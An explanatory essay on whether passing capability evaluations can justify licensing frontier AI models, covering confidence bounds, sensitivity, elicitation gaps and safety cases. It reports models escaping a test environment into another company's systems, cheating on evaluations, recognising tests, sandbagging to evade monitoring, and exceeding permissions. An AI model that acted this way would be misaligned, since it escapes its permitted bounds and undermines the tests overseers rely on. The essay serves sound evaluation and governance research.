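# Whether passing capability evaluations can justify licensing a frontier AI model

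## What a capability evaluation measures and what a license decides

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. These models write text and computer code, answer technical questions and operate other software. Some of the same skills could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon, so developers and governments test the models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, states that highly consequential release decisions already rest partly on these tests.

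When testers look for a dangerous ability in a model and do not find it, people disagree about whether a regulator can treat that result as a reason to approve the model. Few people dispute that if testers do find one, somebody should investigate further or hold the model back.

Which models count as frontier changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a similar definition (no more than a year behind the best) and extends it from models to whole systems. Regulators more often use proxies, such as the computing power used in training or the developer's revenue or spending. Because these proxies can be inaccurate, the models a law covers are not always the ones at the frontier.

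### How testers run an evaluation

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform a dangerous task, or a stand-in for one (a proxy task), when testers try to get it to. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual sequence. Testers work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and take some action, such as withholding release, if it can.

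Suppose testers worry that a new model could let a person with no technical training break into a hospital's computers. They cannot try this on a real hospital, so they set up 50 capture-the-flag puzzles, a common exercise in computer security. Each puzzle is a practice machine with a deliberate weakness, and solving it means getting through that weakness to read a secret line of text.

The choice of threat determines whom the model would be helping and what it would help them do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares a harmful outcome to a gate and a person's existing means (money, expertise, materials, access) to a ladder towards it, to which a model may add rungs. A novice starts near the bottom and a professional criminal group much higher up, so the same score on the 50 puzzles could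 matter a great deal if the model is helping the novice but hardly at all if it is helping the criminals.

Stand-in tasks are unavoidable, partly because realistic tests are hazardous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But stand-in tasks can mislead. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. Testing only protocol writing would therefore have overestimated how much the models helped in the laboratory. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a stand-in can also underestimate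 the danger, if there is a route to the harm that it doesn't test. For example, a model that can't solve hacking puzzles could still get into a hospital's systems by persuading a receptionist to reveal a password.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the common ways developers build the comparison. In a relative assessment, testers compare the new model's puzzle score with that of an older model they have already judged safe enough to release. In a bottleneck assessment for attacks on hospital networks, they ask experts which missing skill stops novices, then choose puzzles that require it. In a threat simulation, the most expensive of the three, they build a replica network, recruit novices, give the model to half of them and measure how much further that half gets.

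The next step is elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Say the model solves 3 of the 50 puzzles when testers just paste in the instructions. The testers find that it refused to attempt 20 of them because its developer had trained it to decline anything that looks like hacking. A refusal reveals little about ability, and a determined user may find a way around it. So the testers switch to a version with weaker refusals, give it a command line and let it retry after errors. It now solves 9.

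*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report capability evaluations, argues that a capability claim describes only a testing configuration unless it explains how the model's performance was elicited. It also cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation affected performance on certain tasks far more than moving from one model version to another did. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match their effort to what a realistic adversary could manage. It also advises them to leave a buffer or put an expiry date on the result, since outsiders keep finding better techniques after release.

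The last ingredient is the threshold, the level at which testers treat the model as having the dangerous capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the published policies of twelve companies, defines capability thresholds as the points at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new protective measures. Such a threshold is described in words, such as "can take a novice into a hospital network", so testers have to convert it into a score. In the example they might pick 15 of 50, because people with some security training typically solve about that many. The Frontier Model Forum calls this conversion one of the most challenging parts of a bottleneck assessment.

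The model passes because it solved 9 puzzles, below the threshold of 15. A pass means that the evaluation did not find the dangerous capability at the set threshold. Some industry documents use the opposite convention, such as when the Frontier Model Forum writes of a model "failing" a bottleneck assessment because it cannot do the tasks, which is the reassuring outcome.

The pass in the example shows only that one version of the model, with one set of tools and one team's effort, solved fewer than 15 of these 50 puzzles. Concluding that the model cannot help a novice break into a hospital takes further assumptions, and concluding that it is safe to release takes even more. Barnett and Thiergart observe that both inferences are implicit in current practice.

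### Two uses of a result

An evaluation result can work as a trigger. If the model had solved 20 puzzles, its score would have led to further tests, restricted access or a halt to the release, but a score of 9 leads to none of these. The company policies that METR compares contain similar rules, which require a developer to stop deployment if a capability of concern appears before adequate protections are in place. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is a government example. It directs US agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily share such a model with the government before release.

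An authority can also use the same result, 9 out of 50, as grounds for a positive license. A positive license is permission to train, deploy or release a model, granted because the authority has seen evidence that the risk is acceptable. Drug regulation is the usual model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They distinguish it from rules that require testing or disclosure but give the regulator no veto, such as the earlier US order that required developers to report certain test results.

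Companies also grant themselves something like a positive license. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that allows the company to deploy a model whose capabilities are "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds. Under this policy, passing the evaluations by a wide enough margin is all or most of what a model needs to be deployed. The chief executive and a designated safety officer judge whether the margin is wide enough.

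The trigger-only view is that evaluation results can justify added scrutiny or restriction but never approval. On this view, solving 20 puzzles is a reason to scrutinize or restrict a model, while solving 9 doesn't justify any decision about it.

### Two legal defaults

How much this view would change depends on what the law says about a model that nobody has ruled on. Under a permissive default, developers may release a model unless someone with authority stops them. Under a prohibitive default, which applies to new drugs, they may not release it until someone with authority approves. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) compares the two to a green light and a red light, and notes that many hybrids lie between them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary on models that anyone can download and modify, argues that powerful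 open models should be "permitted by default", with restriction reserved for unacceptable risks that less burdensome measures cannot deal with.

Two uses and two defaults give four combinations. The table follows the invented model through each.

| | Permitted unless stopped | Forbidden unless approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Result serves only as a trigger** | At 20 puzzles solved, the model gets a closer review. At 9, the developer may release it, as it could have done with no test at all. | At 20, the regulator has one more reason to refuse. At 9, the model stays forbidden, and no lower score would change that. |
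| **Result can be grounds for approval** | The developer needs no license. A pass can still close a review, lift a temporary hold or satisfy the company's own release rule. | At 9, with an argument for why that score means acceptable risk, the regulator may grant a license. |

Where release is the default, the trigger-only view is a modest proposal, since some models get a closer review and the rest are released as before. It is also less strict in practice than it sounds. The developer can release the model that solved 9 puzzles without anyone having to argue that 9 is low enough, because release needs no approval. Even if a regulator sincerely believes that passing never justifies release, every model that passes may still be released.

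If models are banned unless licensed, the same view has drastic consequences, because tests can keep a model off the market but can never justify letting one on. Unless some other kind of evidence can support a license, no model can get one. Evidence about safeguards is the obvious candidate, though the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* predicts that arguments from safeguards will usually still rely on some claims about what the model cannot do. People who want to halt frontier development may welcome this result, but anyone who wants licensing to work as it does for medicines has to explain what evidence an application would contain.

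The default in law can also differ from the default in practice. Executive Order 14409 states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, describes the arrangement that has developed around it as de facto licensing.

### The two positions

Supporters of approval usually propose that a regulator review a safety case rather than a score alone. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

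In a safety case, evaluation results mainly support an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe enough because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues list inability alongside other grounds for confidence in *Safety Cases* (2024), such as controls on the model or evidence that it behaves well. The AI Security Institute says that anyone who uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe is making an inability argument, whether or not they write it down.

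So the question is whether a pass, joined to an argument of this kind, can justify a positive license for a frontier model.

The trigger-only view holds that passing capability evaluations cannot justify a license, because failing to find a capability does not show that it is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that current evaluations readily demonstrate that a model can do something but rarely provide rigorous evidence that it cannot. Barnett and Thiergart come close to the trigger-only view. They would let a developer argue from evaluations if it listed its assumptions and justified them to outside experts, but they think many of those assumptions cannot currently be well justified. If the developer could not meet these conditions, they would have development stop.

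The opposing view is that a pass can be grounds for approval when a sound argument connects it to the harm in question. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, describes assessments that "can establish" that a model presents acceptable risk. The AI Security Institute considers its template a good, indicative argument for systems of low enough capability. But it adds that confidence should fall as results approach the threshold, and that more capable systems will need further arguments, such as ones about safeguards against misuse.

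## How much a passed test lowers the probability of danger

Passing a capability evaluation can lower the probability that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe. The size of the reduction can be calculated statistically, and the simplest case is a model that fails at the tested task in every trial.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the testers build a replica of the hospital's network and let the model attempt the whole break-in 50 times. It fails every time. Its true chance of success on each attempt, p, could still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, a model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that fits the record, testers usually ask which p would produce a record this clean only 5% of the time:

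(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, the testers can exclude success rates above about 5.8% with 95% confidence. They can't exclude a rate of 3%, because a model that succeeds 3% of the time would still fail all 50 attempts about one time in five.

When p is small, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some surgeons were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 50 operations can say with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below about 6%.

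The same equation gives the number of trials needed to exclude a given success rate. Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 trials with no successes, and excluding 0.1% takes 2,995. Each further tenfold reduction in the rate requires about ten times as many trials.

Most models that pass still have some successes. In the puzzle test, the model passed with 9 successes out of 50. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided hypothesis test to handle any number of successes. Testers start by assuming that the model's success rate is at least as high as a safety threshold, p₀. They reject that assumption only if a model at the threshold would rarely score as low as the tested model did.

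In the example, p₀ is 30%, or 15 out of 50. If the puzzles are a random sample of their kind, a model with a true rate of 30% would solve 9 or fewer about 4% of the time, so a score of 9 is decent evidence that the model is below the threshold. A score of 14 would also have been a pass, but a model with a true rate of 30% would score 14 or lower about 45% of the time, so that pass would have been very weak evidence. This is one reason to keep a safety margin between the measured level and the level judged dangerous.

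Many published evaluations are too small for the claims based on them. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their test to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied, meaning they had too few trials to be likely to establish absence even where the capability was absent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reached a similar result for eight public test suites, most of which check whether a model produces harmful answers. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to exclude a 1% rate, but none can exclude a 0.1% rate, because even the largest has only 2,100 prompts. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, a model with a 0.1% rate of harmful answers would give none 59% of the time.

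Requiring zero successes can fail a model that is well below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would succeed at least once in 299 trials about 78% of the time. Testers can allow for this by planning a longer test, such as 473 trials with at most one success allowed, which also excludes a 1% rate.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose using a sequential probability ratio test to reduce the number of trials. After each trial, testers compare how well the results so far fit the threshold rate and a lower, acceptable rate, and they stop once one fits much better than the other. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than fixing the number in advance, with the same guarantees.

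They also derive corrections for testing several capabilities at once. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities, and testers allow a 5% chance of wrongly clearing each. If the errors are independent, the testers have about a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by ten, so excluding a 1% rate takes 528 clean trials per capability instead of 299. The Simes correction, which they also derive, is less strict.

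All of this assumes that testers start by supposing the model is dangerous, but studies of human users often start by supposing it is safe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) argues that safety research should measure uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. If such a study starts by assuming no uplift, then having too few participants or applying a Bonferroni correction makes the model more likely to pass. The laboratory trial that CSIS cites found no significant difference, which does not show that any difference is too small to matter. To show that, researchers would have to start by assuming a harmful amount of uplift and then rule it out.

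A limit on the success rate per attempt also has to be converted into a risk over many attempts. At a rate of 1%, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The conversion is harder for attacks with several steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four steps. Testers start the model at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 trials. They ask how many attempts an attacker could make before these failures no longer show, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task is at most 1%.

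The record covers 169 attempts if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but only 10 if the attacker keeps their progress. The same 40 failures could therefore support a reassuring claim about a hospital that locks intruders out after each mistake, but almost no claim about one that doesn't.

### From a test result to a probability of danger

A 95% confidence limit describes how often the method would mislead testers about a model at the threshold. It does not mean that the model has a 95% probability of being safe. A regulator deciding on a license wants to know how likely the model is to be dangerous now that it has passed.

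Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer. It needs the probability of danger before the test (the prior) and two properties of the test. Sensitivity is the probability that the evaluation detects a dangerous capability when the model has it. Specificity is the probability that a model without the capability passes. A dangerous model passes with probability 1 − sensitivity, so a pass multiplies the odds of danger (the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it isn't) by

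(1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Suppose experts put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 20% before testing, and the test has a specificity of 95%. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe, and 760 of the safe ones would pass. The number of dangerous ones that would also pass depends on the test's sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Dangerous models that pass, out of 200 | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
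|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 20 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 100 | 11.6% |
| 5% | 190 | 20.0% |
| 0% | 200 | 20.8% |

With a sensitivity of 90%, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 2.6%. With a sensitivity of 50%, the probability falls only to 11.6%, still more than half the original figure. If nobody knows the sensitivity, the regulator can't tell which figure in the last column applies. The test in the bottom row flags a few safe models and no dangerous ones, so a pass slightly raises the probability of danger.

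To measure sensitivity, testers need a reference model that they know has the capability, which Kaur calls a positive control. They run the evaluation on it and record how often they detect the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate.

One reference model wouldn't be enough to establish a test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it catches. The equation for clean trials applies here too. To show with 95% confidence that a test catches at least 90% of dangerous models, testers would have to try it on 29 independent dangerous models and catch every one. A developer would probably struggle to find 29 independent models that can each help a novice break into a hospital network. The reference models would also have to resemble the new one. If the new model behaves differently when it detects a test, sensitivity measured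 on more cooperative models will be too high. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests put no upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates.

Sensitivity may also differ between dangers. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats it as a function of severity, so the same tests can catch moderate dangers well but extreme ones poorly. The paper estimates how dangerous a model is by the highest level of danger the tests detect. A missing test can lower this estimate but never raise it, so gaps in testing can make models look safer than they are.

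Specificity, the share of safe models that a test passes, also matters, though it gets less attention. Kaur compares two procedures that both catch 90% of dangerous models. The first wrongly flags 10% of safe models, so a pass cuts the odds of danger to a ninth. The second wrongly flags 85% of them, so a pass cuts the odds by only a third, because even safe models rarely pass. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts to match a single run of the first procedure when testing whether a model produces harmful answers at a rate of 0.1% or 0.05%. A better test can therefore provide the same evidence with far fewer trials.

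These calculations bear on the trigger-only view. Kaur finds that whether detecting a danger is stronger evidence than a pass depends on how common the harm is and what the testers are trying to find out. Suppose they want to know whether a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time or only 0.5% of the time. If it gives none on 520 prompts, the odds of the higher rate fall to about a fourteenth of what they were, which is strong evidence. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds by only about a quarter, while a single harmful answer in the 520 would raise them by about half.

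If the testers instead want to know whether the model can produce some harmful output at all, one reproduced success is nearly enough to show that it can. A clean record barely lowers the probability that it can, since even a capable model might produce the output very rarely. For rare harms, then, the trigger-only view is right that a success is much stronger evidence than a clean record.

### Why more trials do not repair poor coverage

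The calculations so far assume that the trials are independent and represent the conditions in which people will use the model. Real evaluations often violate both assumptions.

Test writers tend to produce many variants of a few basic questions, and a model that fails one variant will probably fail the others. Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent trials would provide the same amount of information. In one of Kaur's examples, questions come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, which reduces the effective number of trials to about 29% of the actual number. At that rate, 299 trials without a success are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the highest success rate consistent with the results rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

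A similar problem arises when testers adapt as they go, because an expert who sends the model a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has in Kaur's terms run one trial rather than a hundred. Sampling several responses to the same prompt doesn't multiply the evidence either. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful answers on four of the prompts. Kaur points out that this gives a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from these figures.

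Enough extra trials can make up for correlated questions, but not for conditions that the test leaves out. If no trial includes a receptionist who might give away a password, 10,000 more puzzles will not reveal that route. Kaur states formally that a clean record supports an upper limit on the rate of harm under test conditions, but not in real use unless the testers add an assumption that links the two. Kaur also compared the prompts in two leading benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attackers.

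Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives somewhere snowy. If snow falls on 1 test drive in 10,000, a team that runs 1,000 drives has a 90% chance of never seeing any, and would need about 30,000 drives for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Srivastava proves that when the expected number of such encounters during testing is small, no method of analysing the results can reliably estimate the risk in use. Testers could deliberately test in snow, but only if they know that snow matters.

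How much testers know about the conditions of use can greatly affect how many trials they need. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies how many trials it takes to estimate a model's performance in many environments at once. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of environments. If they overlap enough, one well-chosen sample can cover them all, and the number grows far more slowly. But the paper also proves that no practical number of tests can establish that a model follows a rule in every case, because all the exceptions could lie in the small share of cases that nobody tested.

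A regulator can at least include this doubt in the calculation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests estimating the probability that an assumption holds and using it to calculate the final figure. Suppose a model passes three evaluations, each with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If the tests err independently, the 20% prior probability of danger falls to about 0.03%. If there is a 10% chance that all three share a gap that lets every dangerous model pass, such as the missing receptionist, the probability falls only to about 2.9%, which is roughly a hundred times higher. Further tests with the same gap would not lower it.

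### The precedent of safety-critical software

Engineers encountered these limits decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and industrial plants. Civil airliners had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and Littlewood and Strigini asked whether testing could show that software met such a standard.

They considered the best possible test result, a program that runs for some time without failing. For an observer with no earlier beliefs about the program, they found that after t hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without one. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure must therefore first watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Stronger prior beliefs shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs.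 In one of their examples, an observer can test for 1,000 hours and wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion after the test, the observer essentially has to believe it beforehand.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using the formula for clean trials. They calculated that testers running one copy of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

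Butler and Finelli also describe a case in which testing can work. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. Capability evaluations also vary in how long each trial takes. Developers can automate thousands of hacking puzzles, but a trial in which novices try to break into a replica network requires human participants and takes weeks, so it will rarely include 299 independent attempts, let alone 2,995.

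In a follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were then whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that marked the results could be trusted. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

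Regulators kept approving aircraft software despite these results. Aviation guidance at the time relied on good development practice and documentation instead of a numerical target for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini criticized this as adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody could prove the required reliability. Guidance for the British nuclear industry was more cautious. Engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

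How far this precedent applies to frontier models depends on how small the risk has to be, which depends on how bad the harm is. Many automated tests can feasibly rule out a 1% success rate, and that may be enough for some harms. For a harm that would be intolerable at a probability of one in a million, ruling out that risk would take about 3 million clean, representative trials, so the case for a license would have to rest mostly on other evidence.

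A pass lowers the probability of danger whenever the test flags dangerous models more often than safe ones, but the size of the drop depends on quantities that the score doesn't include. Suppose two developers each report that their model solved 9 of 50 puzzles. If the first has checked its test on models known to be capable and chosen puzzles that represent real hospital networks, its pass might lower the probability of danger from 20% to 2.6%. If the second has done neither, the same score might leave the probability close to 20%.

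## The case that test results can only justify restrictions

Someone who holds the trigger-only view can agree that passing a good test lowers the probability that a model is dangerous and still refuse to count the result towards a license. The reasoning has six steps.

1. If a model does a dangerous task in a test, it has the ability to do that task.
2. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the test may have missed it.
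3. Testers have no reliable way to tell which.
4. So results show the least a model can do (a lower bound on its capability) but not the most (an upper bound).
5. Approving a model requires an upper bound.
6. So results cannot justify approval.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a companion to their *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart defend the steps that lead to the lower bound. They say much less about what approval requires, although the conclusion depends on it.

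### What a success proves

Barnett and Thiergart treat a success as conclusive. A model that breaks into a practice machine has shown that it can do so, and security measures have to allow for at least that much. How far the skill extends is less clear. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but the problems real attackers work on don't come from a standard set.

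Even a success needs checking, because the model may have cheated. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, has found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model can appear to complete a difficult task by exploiting the task or its surroundings. For example, a model credited with solving 20 of the 50 hospital puzzles might have found a file of answers.

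Testers can often tell from the record of a run whether a model really broke into a system, and one such break-in is enough to show that it can. They can't conclude from a failed run that the model is incapable of breaking in, because the record doesn't show what the model would have done with different help.

### Why a capable model might fail

In 2024, the benchmark CyberSecEval 2 tested whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. Barnett and Thiergart report that another team, working on Project Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It then exploited 71% of the flaws with a single attempt at each and 100% with several. A regulator who had taken 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of 20, although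 nobody had retrained the model.

Testers still find an elicitation gap in models newer than GPT-4 Turbo, meaning a difference between what a test measures and what the model could do with better elicitation. In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular measured how much of this gap comes from the token budget, which is how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model may process before testers stop it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. It warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it above a danger threshold.

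Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. If success on the hospital puzzles rose with budget as it did in AISI's example, the model that solved 9 of 50 would reach the threshold of 15 with about five times the budget. An attacker could easily afford this, since AISI's runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

The usual token limits were once reasonable because many earlier models got stuck quickly, so extra tokens added cost without adding successes. AISI dates the change to about November 2025, and a tester who kept using the old limits could not have seen it in the scores.

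AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later in 2026, measures the same gap in working time. It estimates the longest hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, that a leading model can complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. No model could complete an attack on one practice network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

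These measurements also give testers a partial way to tell whether a model failed because it lacks the ability or because its budget was too small. They can raise the budget in stages and watch the score. If the score is still rising when they stop, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. If it has levelled off, a larger budget probably wouldn't help. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

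If a model's score levels off as it is given more tokens, testers can rule out only a shortage of tokens as the reason it failed. GPT-4 Turbo improved because of new scaffolding, and more tokens with the old scaffolding might have changed very little. Barnett and Thiergart write that testers have no principled method for telling whether they have elicited a model's best performance, and the AISI studies don't provide one.

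Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a model can learn a missing skill while it works. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may look safe, yet learn enough from the material it is working with to complete the whole task.

Better elicitation doesn't help with a route to harm that nobody thought to test, such as through the hospital receptionist who gives away a password. Barnett and Thiergart think testers will struggle to list every such route, partly because models learn from different material than people do. For instance, a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that human experts miss. Barnett and Thiergart expect the problem to get harder as models become more powerful.

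### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and several now report it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model put such awareness into words significantly more than earlier models did. That month it also described the rates of evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant, and added that the model didn't always put its awareness into words. Counting a model's remarks about being tested will therefore miss some cases of awareness.

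In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of staged extreme situations. The model had often remarked that the situations looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust that it would behave the same way in real ones.

Those situations tested what a model chooses to do, whereas a capability evaluation tests what it can do. Awareness distorts a capability evaluation mainly if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model could sandbag undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring.

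*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of AISI's findings, reports that some models could sandbag when testers prompted them to, but that AISI had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. These findings show that some models are able to sandbag but leave open whether they would do so unprompted.

A pass is weaker evidence if the model could have underperformed without anyone noticing, whether or not it did. A low score could then come from a weak model or from a strong one that was holding back, so a regulator would need some other reason to believe that the model wasn't holding back.

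A dispute about GPT-6 Astra shows how this doubt applies mainly to reassuring results. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed their permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra did so 0% of the time. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions whether this is good evidence, partly because of evaluation awareness. If Astra had exceeded its permissions half the time, hardly anyone would have dismissed the result because the model knew it was being tested.

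### The latest point at which to act

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can indicate the latest point at which somebody must act. If a model solves 20 of the 50 puzzles, somebody must act now, but they may have needed to act months earlier, when a weaker test missed the same ability. Barnett and Thiergart therefore warn against waiting for an evaluation to reveal a problem. They also doubt that the trigger will go off in time, which goes further than the trigger-only view requires.

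Their doubt is especially serious for a license to train, because a developer that wants to train a larger model can only test the one it has. It therefore looks for precursors, which are easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one. If the current model can't yet solve simple hacking puzzles, for example, the developer assumes that some further training is safe.

Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption that an easier skill will appear early enough to warn of a dangerous one is poorly supported. The gap between the two may be smaller than the developer expected, so that the model acquires the dangerous skill before the next scheduled test. The model may also acquire both skills at once, perhaps because a single improvement in training produced them.

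Under one proposal, developers would commit in advance to red lines, which are test results that would halt development until somebody can make a more principled case for safety. Because tests miss some capabilities, the red lines would be set well below the level that a reliable test would justify. The proposal would also give outside auditors the same access to a model as the developer's own staff.

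Barnett and Thiergart expect a developer that crosses a red line to face strong pressure to apply a quick, incomplete fix, or to argue that the science of evaluation is too immature to justify a halt. The second argument should worry people who think test results can only justify restrictions, because it uses their own doubts about testing to oppose a restriction. Barnett and Thiergart admit that they have no adequate answer to what would make AI systems safe instead.

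### If-then commitments

A milder policy lets development continue until a test reveals a dangerous capability, and then requires safeguards. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if the mitigations aren't ready.

In its main example, X is the ability to give a novice enough advice to have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

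If-then commitments are appealing largely because people can agree on them without agreeing about the future. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can sign because safeguards would then be required soon, and someone who expects no dangerous models can sign because the condition would never apply. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, adds in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that managers hire more people to work on safety and security once they see that a missing safeguard could one day delay a product.

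*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research group GovAI, says that Anthropic published the first such framework, that 11 other companies followed, and that the frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

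Anthropic (2026) announced a revised version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reads the revision as basically replacing hard commitments with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. If this reading is right, the company that first adopted if-then rules has moved closer to a safety case that it judges itself.

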